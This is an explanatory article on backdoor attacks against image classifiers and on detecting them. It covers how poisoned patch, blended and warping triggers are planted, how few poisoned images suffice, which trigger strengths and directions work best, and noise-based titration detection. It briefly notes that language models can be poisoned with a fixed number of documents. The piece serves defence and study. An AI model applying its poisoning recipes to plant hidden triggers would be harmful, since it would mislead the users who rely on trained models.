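# Detecting backdoored neural networks from their response to noise, their class boundaries and their target class

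## What a backdoor is and what a detector can observe

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network that makes it produce an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves as its user expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained a network that recognises US traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker was present. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

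Backdoors are a supply-chain risk because many users pay someone else to train a network or download one that a stranger trained. They receive a file of millions of numbers and have to work out from that file, or from how the network behaves, whether anyone has tampered with it.

### Logits, confidence, margin and boundary

Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image, computes a score called a logit for each class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and deer and an image's logits are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier predicts "cat" with 84% confidence.

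The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. In the example it is 2 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for deer. Margin and confidence are closely related, but softmax compresses differences between large margins. With two classes, a margin of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%, and doubling the margin raises the confidence by less than 0.005 percentage points. So an abnormally strong preference for one class could be clear in a network's margins but barely visible in its confidences.

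If we change the cat picture little by little, the cat margin may fall to zero, and beyond that point the network predicts another class. The inputs at which the predicted class changes make up the decision boundary. For a colour image of 32×32 pixels, this boundary lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. It can't be drawn, but anyone who can query the network can find points on it by moving away from an image in some direction and noting where the label changes.

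### Planting a backdoor with 2,500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

Suppose an attacker picks "deer" as the target class, the class to which triggered inputs should go. The attacker designs a patch of 3×3 coloured pixels, takes 2,500 training images from the other nine classes, pastes the patch in the same corner of each, and changes all their labels to "deer". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is then 5%. In symbols, each altered image is

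x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

where x is the original image, u holds the colours of the patch, m is a mask equal to 1 on the nine patch pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch covers less than 1% of the image. But the training set now holds 7,500 images with the label "deer", and a third of them are patched pictures of something else.

The attacker doesn't need to do anything else. Whoever trains the network follows the usual procedure, adjusting the weights to reduce the total error over all 50,000 labelled images. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write this total as the ordinary loss on the clean images plus the same loss on the poisoned ones. In a patched image of a frog, only the patch supports the label "deer", and all 2,500 altered images share that patch. A network can fit both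 the clean and the poisoned images by treating the patch as overriding evidence for deer.

Gu and colleagues compared a backdoored network to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that looks for the trigger and can overrule the classifier. Their attacker could not change the architecture, so a single set of weights had to do both jobs. In a digit classifier, they found that some first-layer filters seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

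This attack can work with far less than 5% of the training data poisoned. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) used 50 poisoned images, or 0.1%, and the network still assigned 99.92% of test images with the 3×3 trigger patch to the target class.

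### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

Measuring an untrusted network's accuracy on held-out test images does not reveal a backdoor, because those images do not carry the trigger. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, networks with the 3×3 patch backdoor averaged 91.59% accuracy on clean test images, and clean networks averaged 91.61%. In experiments by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, adding a backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases lowered it.

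Poisoning can lower a network's accuracy, though. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained backdoored CIFAR-10 networks at a poisoning rate of 10%, each with a twin that had the same training recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images. The backdoored networks' accuracy was 2.06 points lower. Only someone who has the twin can measure that difference, and ordinary training choices can have as large an effect. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the twins' accuracy fell from 93.71% to 91.09%. A user who sees 91% accuracy on a downloaded network therefore cannot tell from that figure whether the network was poisoned or trained with a poor schedule.

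### Kinds of trigger

The patch is the simplest trigger and the easiest for a person to spot. A blended trigger mixes the pattern into the image at partial strength, like a watermark. The formula above becomes x̃ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ u, with α between 0 and 1. The pattern may cover a few pixels or the whole image. Yang and colleagues also tested a faint 3×3 patch with α = 0.2, which redirected 96.86% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of 5%. An additive trigger is similar, but it adds a small fixed amount to the pixel values, for instance in a chessboard pattern too weak to notice.

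A warping trigger distorts the image instead of adding a pattern to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly and smoothly, and people are bad at noticing such distortions. A sample-specific trigger changes each input differently, often because a second network generates the change for each image, so there is no single pattern for a defender to recover.

These families overlap. *WaNet* applies one fixed warp, but the warp changes different pixels in different pictures, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes the attack as sample-specific. There are also clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves every label correct and alters only images that already belong to the target class.

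### Which classes the attacker redirects

The running example is an all-to-one attack, in which the patch is meant to make the network classify images of every class as deer. A one-to-one attack redirects a single source class, such as cats, to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class has its own target class. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify each digit with the trigger as the next digit up.

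"One-to-one" describes what the attacker intends, but the network may learn something broader. In a one-to-one patch attack on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the trigger redirected 92.16% of source-class images and 54.27% of images from other classes. The second figure fell to 24.55% when they added triggered images of those other classes, with correct labels, to the training data. Many detectors look for a change that pushes every class towards the target. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning Backdoors* that a backdoor tied to one source class can escape such detectors.

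### Judging a model or judging an input

A defender can test whether a network contains a backdoor or whether a particular input carries a trigger. A method for one task may be useless for the other.

A detector that judges a whole model usually runs before deployment, when there is time for a slow computation. It gives one verdict per network, perhaps with a guess at the target class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) stress in *MM-BD* that this is difficult because the defender has never seen the trigger and does not know what kind it is. A detector that judges individual inputs runs while the network is in use. During an attack, it has the advantage that the trigger is present in the image, but it must decide quickly and let nearly all clean inputs through.

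A third option is to search the training data for altered images, but someone who has only the finished network can't do this. Only a minority of published defences work this way. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods work after training.

### What the defender has to work with

Detection methods differ considerably in what they require of the defender, and a comparison that ignores this is unfair to the methods that require little.

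| What the defender has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Weights | Reading internal activations, and computing gradients, which show how to change an input so as to raise a chosen logit |
| Logits for any input | Measuring confidence and margin, but searching for extreme inputs only by trial and error |
| Predicted labels only | Counting how often the prediction changes under noise, and locating a boundary step by step |
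| A few clean examples | Starting from realistic inputs, and checking what normal behaviour looks like |
| Reference models | Comparing the suspect with networks known to be clean or backdoored, and setting a threshold for alarm |

Researchers call access to the weights "white-box" and access to only the inputs and outputs "black-box". Neither term covers access to clean examples. Abad and colleagues describe a small trusted set of these as a standard assumption. Yang and colleagues, for example, use ten images per class for most of their detectors, while Wang and colleagues use none for detection.

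Reference models are a much stronger requirement. Wang and colleagues rule them out because a user who already had a clean network for the same task could use that one instead. The defender can instead train a collection of small stand-in networks, some with backdoors and some without, and fit a second classifier to tell them apart. This takes a lot of clean data and computing time, and the classifier may not work on triggers that were absent from the collection.

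### Scoring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network gives the attacker's label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test distribution, while Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class. The narrower definition is better. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are deer, so if deer is the target class, a clean network that recognises most deer would have an attack success rate of around 9% under the wider definition.

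The usual summary of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random backdoored case a higher score than a random clean one. Ten backdoored and ten clean networks make 100 such pairs. If the backdoored network has the higher score in 87 of them, the AUROC is 0.87. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 0.5 on average.

AUROC measures ranking without a threshold, but a user must choose one to accept or reject a network. The false positive rate is the share of clean models or inputs that the detector flags at that threshold. When backdoors are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If ten of 1,000 downloaded networks have a backdoor, a detector that catches nine of them with a false positive rate of 5% also flags about 50 clean networks, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. At the same rate, a detector of triggered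 inputs would reject 500 of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images.

How far to trust such figures depends partly on how many models were tested and what counts as a detection. Studies of whole models often test only a few, because each one takes a full training run. Yang and colleagues test ten clean networks per dataset, five times each, so one that is flagged every time adds ten percentage points to the false positive rate. Like Wang and colleagues, they count a detection as correct only if the method identifies the right target class, which is a stricter standard than raising an alarm.

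### Where a backdoor might show

Accuracy on ordinary images reveals little about whether a network has a backdoor, so researchers have studied behaviour that a normal test does not measure. One approach is to feed the network noisy inputs and compute the titration score, which is the share of these inputs that the network classifies with confidence above a chosen threshold. Another is to add random noise to one image many times and measure how often the predicted class stays the same. This property is called local smoothness, and it can help to judge a single input.

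Other methods study how the classes divide up the input space. They examine the decision boundaries and look for a shortcut, a small change that moves inputs from many classes into the target class. A defender can also work without real images, using an optimiser to search the whole input space for the input that the network assigns to each class by the widest margin. The largest margin it finds for a class is that class's maximum margin statistic, and the defender checks whether one class has a far larger value than the rest.

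## How trigger complexity, model capacity and overfitting govern backdoor learning

A network shows these signs only if it has learned the trigger. Whether it learns a rule such as "this patch means deer" depends on how flexible the network is, how many training images carry the patch, and how easily a classifier can tell the patch from ordinary image content.

### Bias, variance and a rare pattern

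Suppose we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. For squared error, its expected error at a given input splits into three parts:

expected error = (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions + label noise

The difference inside the brackets is the bias. It is large when the model is too rigid to express the right answer, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The variance is large when predictions change a lot from one sample to the next, as with a curve that passes through every data point. Such a curve overfits because it follows chance features of the sample that won't recur in new data. Regularisation reduces variance but increases bias, usually by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss.

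A poisoned training set contains a rare pattern that contradicts the rest of the data. A model with high bias can't fit this exception, so it classifies frogs with the trigger patch as frogs and ends training with a few errors. A model with high variance is sensitive to small parts of its training set, including the small part that the attacker controls.

A rough calculation makes this more concrete. Take a linear classifier, and suppose the trigger adds a signal of strength α along one direction in which clean images don't vary. If the classifier puts weight v on that direction, the trigger adds vα to the score of the target class. Overturning the original class takes a push of some size c, so v must reach c/α. With a penalty of λv², that weight costs λc²/α². The benefit is a lower loss on the poisoned images, worth at most pG, where p is the poisoning rate and G is the loss saved per poisoned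 image. Learning the trigger therefore lowers the total only if

pα² > λc²/G

When the penalty λ is large, the inequality fails and the rare triggered examples stay misclassified. When λ is small, the inequality holds, and the extra weight on the trigger's direction does not reduce clean accuracy because clean images have no component along that direction. The left-hand side shows that an attacker can make up for fewer poisoned images with a stronger trigger. For example, enlarging a square patch from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels quadruples both its area and α².

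"Overfitting" is a slightly awkward word for this outcome, because the backdoored network has generalised from the poisoned images. A network that had merely memorised 2,500 mislabelled images would still recognise a new frog with the patch as a frog. The backdoored network classifies it as a deer because it has learned that the patch means "deer", a rule that holds throughout the training set but is false outside it.

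The main studies do not explicitly link bias and variance to backdoors, so that link is an interpretation. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) discusses complexity and overfitting, while *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) discusses capacity. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) comes closest to making the link explicit. Its review of earlier work connects backdoors to benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts new data well.

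### The backdoor learning curve

Cinà and colleagues measure how readily a model learns a backdoor by introducing the poisoned images gradually. They train the model to minimise

L(clean images) + β · L(poisoned images) + λΩ(w)

where L is the loss, w the weights, Ω a penalty such as the sum of squared weights, and β a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the poisoned images have no influence. At β = 1 they count in full, as in an ordinary poisoned training run. For each β, the researchers take the best weights w*(β) and compute the loss on triggered test images, treating the attacker's label as correct. A plot of that loss against β is the backdoor learning curve. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, the model is easy to backdoor.

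The steepness at β = 0 has a formula. At the best weights the gradient of the objective is zero:

∇L_clean + β∇L_poison + λ∇Ω = 0

When β rises a little, the best weights move, but the equation must still hold. Differentiating it with respect to β gives

∇L_poison + H · dw*/dβ = 0, so dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹∇L_poison

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, which describes how sharply it curves around its minimum. By the chain rule, the loss on triggered test images changes at the rate

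dL_test/dβ = −∇L_test · H⁻¹∇L_poison

The poisoned training images and the triggered test images share the trigger, so their gradients tend to point the same way, and the loss falls. Regularisation affects the loss through H. If Ω is the sum of squared weights, the penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, which shrinks H⁻¹ and flattens the curve. The same expression is a sum of influence functions, an older tool for estimating how much each training example affects a prediction.

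To compare models on one scale, Cinà and colleagues convert the rate into a backdoor learning slope:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(dL_test/dβ at β = 0)

A slope near 0 means a small amount of poisoned data hardly affects the model, and a slope near 1 means the loss on triggered images drops sharply as soon as poisoned data is added. For simple models, a designer can compute θ without retraining on poisoned data for every setting. But the calculation needs examples of the trigger, so it measures vulnerability only to triggers the designer has thought of.

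### Models that learn the task and miss the trigger

Cinà and colleagues first experimented with models whose training loss is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. They used logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Some of the SVMs used a radial basis function kernel, which lets the boundary curve, and a parameter γ controls how tightly it can curve.

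Each model separated two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, or aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. It was trained on 1,500 images and tested on 500. For photographs, the classifiers used features from AlexNet, a pretrained image network.

The attack was meant to swap the two classes, but a linear model can't do this with a single trigger. The trigger adds the same amount to a linear score whatever the image shows, so it can push sevens towards "1" or ones towards "7" but not both. The researchers therefore had to give each class its own trigger. More generally, a fixed patch that always means "deer" is simple to learn, while a trigger whose effect depends on the rest of the image requires a more flexible model.

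Within these limits, the results followed the formula. Weak regularisation, more poisoned images and larger or more visible triggers all made the loss on triggered images fall sooner. The loss on clean test images hardly changed if the classifier was flexible enough. Linear classifiers had to increase the size of their weights to learn the backdoor, but an SVM with a large γ and a small λ was already complex enough to learn it without doing so. Many of the seven training images with the most influence on a prediction carried the trigger in complex classifiers, but not in simple ones.

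For some settings of λ and γ, the classifier was accurate on clean images and also resisted the backdoor. For the SVM with the curved boundary, this region combined strong regularisation with a small γ. The region shrank when the researchers made the trigger larger or more visible. The inequality above would suggest this, because a larger α² satisfies it at penalties that were high enough to block the backdoor when α² was smaller.

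The paper is inconsistent about where the region lies for linear classifiers. One sentence places it among "low-regularized classifiers", but the paper advises designers to regularise as much as possible and accept a small loss of accuracy. The derivation and the curved-boundary results support the advice. The sentence is probably a slip, because the paper's own curves show lightly regularised linear classifiers learning the trigger quickly. Those curves also count against reading the sentence as a claim that linear models are rigid enough without a penalty. A similar slip appears in the comparison of influential images, where the "low-complexity" digit classifier has λ = 0.001 and the "high-complexity" one has λ = 0.01, the reverse of the paper's convention. Some software sets regularisation through an inverse parameter, and confusing that parameter with λ would explain both slips.

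### Larger networks and longer training

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two standard image networks, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and the 50-layer ResNet-50, on all ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

| Network | Poisoning rate | Epochs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
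| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, using the larger ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 raised the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points, and training five times as long raised it by roughly 10. Both changes also improved clean accuracy, so a user who picked the network with the highest clean accuracy would pick the most vulnerable one here. None of the eight networks is both accurate and resistant, so the safe region found in simple classifiers has no clear counterpart in this table. The comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity, because the two networks also differ in the design of their layers.

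The success rates at 5% look low compared with the near-perfect rate of Yang and colleagues' patch attack, which sent every class to one target. The Imagenette attack sent each class to the next one in the list, so the network had to recognise the original object as well as detect the trigger.

The slopes for these networks are harder to interpret. The exact formula is unstable for deep networks, so the researchers estimated the rate from the drop in loss between β = 0 and a small positive β. With β = 0.01, all eight slopes lay between 0.9955 and 0.9992 because the arctangent squeezes large values together. Undoing the arctangent makes the differences between the networks clear. At the 5% poisoning rate, giving the poisoned images a hundredth of their normal weight produced about a fifth of the eventual drop in loss in ResNet-18 after 10 epochs and nearly four-fifths in ResNet-50 after 50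 epochs.

### Memorization capacity

These experiments vary capacity indirectly, through penalties, layers and epochs. Manoj and Blum define the spare capacity that a backdoor needs, which they call memorization capacity, and prove when an attack is possible. Memorization capacity is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a model class can label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data.

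In a two-dimensional example, every clean cat is the point (−1, 0) and every clean deer is the point (1, 0). A classifier predicts "deer" when its score, x₁ + wx₂, is positive. The trigger changes x₂ from 0 to 1, so a triggered cat is the point (−1, 1), with a score of −1 + w. If w = 0 the classifier predicts "cat", and if w = 2 it predicts "deer". Clean inputs have x₂ = 0, so w does not affect their scores. This class of classifiers can therefore give triggered cats either label without misclassifying clean inputs, so its memorization capacity is at least 1.

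If the clean inputs instead fill a disc around the origin, with the cats on the left and the deer on the right, any change in w tilts the boundary and mislabels a wedge of clean inputs. No label can then be chosen freely, so the capacity is zero.

Manoj and Blum prove that this quantity decides the matter in their setting. If the capacity with respect to the available triggers is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

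(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the model class can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear. An attacker who has enough poisoned examples therefore succeeds even if they are a vanishing share of the training set.

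Images are closer to the first example than to the second. If clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) gives the required d as order (s + log(1/δ))/γ², where γ now denotes the distance between the clean data and the decision boundary. The earlier paper needed an extra logarithmic factor.

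The theorems assume that labels are noise-free and that the learner finds a classifier with no training errors. They also count an attack as possible only if some classifier fits the poisoned examples and exactly matches the true labels on clean data, but a real attacker can accept a classifier that does both imperfectly. In the disc example, tilting the boundary slightly would reduce accuracy only a little and might still redirect many inputs if the trigger were strong, so zero capacity does not guarantee protection.

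Spare capacity also hides the attack during training, because a flexible model fits clean and poisoned examples together without error. Manoj and Blum prove that if the triggers are shorter than the gap between the classes and the learner limits the size of its weights accordingly, it cannot perfectly fit a training set with enough poisoned examples, so the remaining training error is a sign of poisoning.

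They extend this to adversarial training, in which the learner alters each image within set limits to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains on the altered images. If the limits allow the trigger, and the learner has enough data and can solve the training problem, it either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or gets a high loss and can reject the data. A related pair of theorems shows that removing enough poisoned examples and learning a backdoor-resistant classifier are nearly equivalent problems, in that a method for one gives a method for the other.

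On MNIST, with a faint X in the corner as the trigger and 0 as the target digit, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary training on data that was 5% poisoned, and the training error was 1%. With adversarial training, the attack success rate fell to 0% at the same poisoning rate and was 5% when 30% of the data were poisoned. The training error on altered images rose from 9% with no poisoning to 13% at the 5% rate and 41% at the 30% rate. Detecting poisoning from the rise from 9% to 13% requires knowing that 9% is normal, and the method also needs the training data.

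### The size and direction of a constant trigger

Memorization capacity concerns whether an attack can work at all. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) examines how well an attack works when the trigger is constant, meaning that it adds the same vector to every input. The paper defines an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean inputs and on triggered inputs both shrink with more data at least as fast as a clean model's error does.

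Their upper bounds on both errors have two parts. The first is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample, multiplied by 1/(1 − p) for clean inputs and by 1/p for triggered ones, so a high poisoning rate p hurts clean accuracy and a low one hurts the attack. The second, which they call a bias term, measures how far clean data extend in the direction of the trigger. Unlike the bias described above, this term represents confusion between clean and triggered inputs, and more data does not remove it.

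An attack's success therefore depends on the poisoning rate, the length and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. A longer trigger moves inputs further from the clean data, so the two are less easily confused. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. If the data are Gaussian, that is the direction of lowest variance, and the necessary length grows as the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length succeeds in that direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why invisible triggers work, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

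The experiments agree with the theory on the trigger's magnitude. Raising the pixel value of a square patch on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 30, on a scale that runs to 255, raised the attack success rate from 87% to 99%. The evidence on the trigger's direction is less clear. In a two-dimensional simulation, the attack worked best along the low-variance axis, but that axis was also perpendicular to the line between the two classes, so either property could explain the result.

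### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) hold the test trigger fixed and find that as the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then falls. In the results discussed so far, which did not hold the test trigger fixed, stronger triggers always favoured the attacker. The fixed test trigger represents an attacker who can edit training images at will but may have to use a small sticker on a real road sign.

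They analyse linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the average weight that the classifier puts on the trigger's direction is close to

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where α is the training strength and A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the penalty and the poisoning rate. For small α, the weight grows because the trigger becomes easier to distinguish from noise. For large α, the trigger is so strong that a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and training has no reason to add more. The peak is at α = √(B/C).

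The push that a trigger gives at test time is its strength multiplied by this weight. If the test trigger has a fixed strength, the push follows h(α) up and down. If it has the same strength as in training, the push is

α · h(α) = Aα² / (B + Cα²)

which only ever rises, towards a ceiling of A/C. Setting all three constants to 1 shows both effects.

| Training strength α | Weight on the trigger | Push with test strength fixed at 0.5 | Push with test strength equal to α |
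|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Wang and colleagues strengthen the trigger in training and testing together, which corresponds to the last column. Cinà and colleagues likewise compare whole attacks with small and large triggers. Flynn and colleagues' work corresponds to the second-to-last column. The findings are compatible, but a claim that "stronger triggers work better" is incomplete unless it specifies which strength is changing.

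Flynn and colleagues also found the peak in a nonlinear model, a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2 patch, a 5% poisoning rate and a fixed test trigger. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success again rose and then fell as the training trigger became stronger. Clean accuracy increased, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit distort the rest of the classifier less. In their theory, this gain in clean accuracy depends on having limited data for the number of dimensions and disappears when data are unlimited.

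Low-variance directions were again the most effective, in both the theory and the ResNet-18 experiment. Clean data do little to keep the classifier's weight small in such directions.

Real networks learn their own features, which linear theories leave out. Seddik and Seddik (2026) address this in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* by comparing a linear classifier with one that also has a single quadratic unit, which responds to the square of the input along one direction. Because the test trigger matches the training trigger, success rises to a ceiling and stays there.

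In the linear classifier, the weight on the trigger grows in proportion to pα, and the trigger multiplies it by α again, so the push is proportional to pα², as in the rough calculation above. The quadratic unit's response to the trigger is α², and training sets its weight in proportion to pα², so the push is proportional to pα⁴. For the same push, an attacker who cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 must make the trigger 10 times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the classifier with the quadratic unit. On Gaussian data that imitate two MNIST digits, with 1% of the source class poisoned, the attack success rate was 97% with the quadratic unit and 15% without it.

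Seddik and Seddik write that triggers along high-variance directions are easier for the attacker, which contradicts the other two theories. Their formula implies the opposite, since the trigger strength it requires is proportional to the standard deviation of clean data along the trigger. The formula agrees with the other studies, so the remark looks like a mistake. Their experiments used the direction of highest variance, which by the formula requires the strongest trigger.

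They also present their result as consistent with evidence that poisoning a language model takes a roughly constant number of documents regardless of corpus size, but the match is loose. In their formula, a fixed trigger needs a fixed share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples would grow with the corpus. Manoj and Blum's theorem does give a constant number, because a learner with no training errors has fitted every poisoned example, however rare.

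### What a detector should see

These theories help explain why clean accuracy reveals so little about whether a network has a backdoor. Seddik and Seddik find that the effects of poisoning on the two classes cancel to first order, so clean accuracy changes in proportion to the square of the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that square is 0.0001.

A detector should find unusual sensitivity along the trigger's direction. When Cinà and colleagues plotted the weights of a poisoned linear SVM, high values appeared in the lower right corner, where they had placed the patch. Flynn and Granziol (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derive the same effect for linear regression, where both the weights and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input align with the poison. They caution that the derivation does not extend to deep networks or cover warping triggers.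 For an all-to-one attack with a constant trigger, the sensitivity should appear as a shortcut into the target class.

A backdoor uses spare capacity that affects the network's output on inputs unlike ordinary images, so a detector has to test such inputs. It can use random noise, in which case the titration score may depend on the trigger's intensity. Or it can search for extreme inputs, where overfitting to the trigger may produce an unusually large margin for the target class.

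A backdoor should be easier to detect when the network has learned the trigger well. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found that predictions are more stable around triggered inputs than around clean ones, and that the difference is larger for more successful attacks. A partly learned backdoor, such as the one in ResNet-18 at 41.6% success, should be harder to detect. A backdoor planted with a very strong training trigger might be too, because the network is less sensitive to the trigger. In the table of pushes above, raising the training strength from 1 to 10 cuts the weight on the trigger from 0.50 to 0.10. The attacker then needs a strong trigger at test time as well.

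Clean networks also have spare capacity, which is the main difficulty for a detector. Manoj and Blum trained a digit classifier on unpoisoned data that had 1% test error, but they could make it fail on essentially every image by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore normal, so to identify a backdoored network, a detector has to show that the same change works on many inputs, or that changes favor one class far more than the others.

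## How backdoored networks respond to noise

Random noise is about the easiest input for a defender to try, because it requires no clean images, no guess about the trigger, and no output from the network beyond its confidences. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) takes the idea from the study of dynamical systems, where researchers add noise to a black-box system to find out whether it is chaotic or random. The paper calls the procedure titration, after the chemical technique of gradually adding a solution until a reaction occurs.

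### The titration curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for each pixel and colour, and multiply all of them by a noise strength σ. Add the result to a real image, or use it as an image by itself.
2. Run the network on this input and record its confidence.
3. Repeat for many inputs. The titration score is the share of them with confidence above a threshold γ, such as 0.95.
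4. Increase σ, compute the score again, and plot the score against σ.

Suppose we feed ten images of pure noise, all at the same σ, to a clean network and to one with the deer backdoor. The results might look like this:

| Noise image | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | frog, 0.62 | deer, 0.999 |
| 2 | bird, 0.48 | deer, 0.98 |
| 3 | frog, 0.97 | deer, 0.999 |
| 4 | cat, 0.55 | deer, 0.996 |
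| 5 | frog, 0.88 | deer, 0.97 |
| 6 | truck, 0.39 | bird, 0.71 |
| 7 | bird, 0.93 | deer, 0.998 |
| 8 | frog, 0.96 | deer, 0.995 |
| 9 | ship, 0.44 | deer, 0.999 |
| 10 | frog, 0.81 | deer, 0.992 |

At γ = 0.95, the clean network scores 20% because two of its ten predictions count, and the backdoored network scores 90% because nine of its ten do. At γ = 0.99, the scores are 0% and 70%. Each σ gives one point on each network's curve. In Erichson and colleagues' experiments, the curves of backdoored networks generally rose quickly as σ increased, while those of clean networks rose slowly. Pure noise gave nearly the same curves as noise added to real images, so the defender needs no data.

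The score uses only the confidences, but the predicted classes are also informative. If nearly all the confident predictions are "deer", a defender can guess that "deer" is the target class. But the clean network in the example labels half of the noise images "frog", so a skew towards one class is suspicious only if it is unusually strong.

### Why noise leads to the target class

Erichson and colleagues first noticed the effect in a four-class example, where they had added a 3×3 patch to 10% of the training images. They took images from the three non-target classes, increased σ from 0 to 10, and tracked the average logits over 200 random draws. The logits hardly moved in the clean network, but in the backdoored network they moved towards the target class, which the paper describes as a "sink" for noisy images.

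A first-order calculation shows what kind of effect this is. Let Z be the logit of some class, and let g be its gradient, meaning the list of numbers that give how fast Z changes with each pixel value. If we add noise ση to the image, then for small σ

ΔZ ≈ σ · (g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …)

Each η has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent, so

expected ΔZ ≈ 0, and standard deviation of ΔZ ≈ σ · √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

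The square root is the length, or norm, of the gradient. For every image and every class, including the target class, weak noise therefore spreads the logit out but does not raise or lower it on average. When Erichson and colleagues measured the spread over 1,000 draws of noise, it matched the formula at small σ. A steady drift towards one class must come from the nonlinear part of the network's response, because the linear part does not shift the logits on average.

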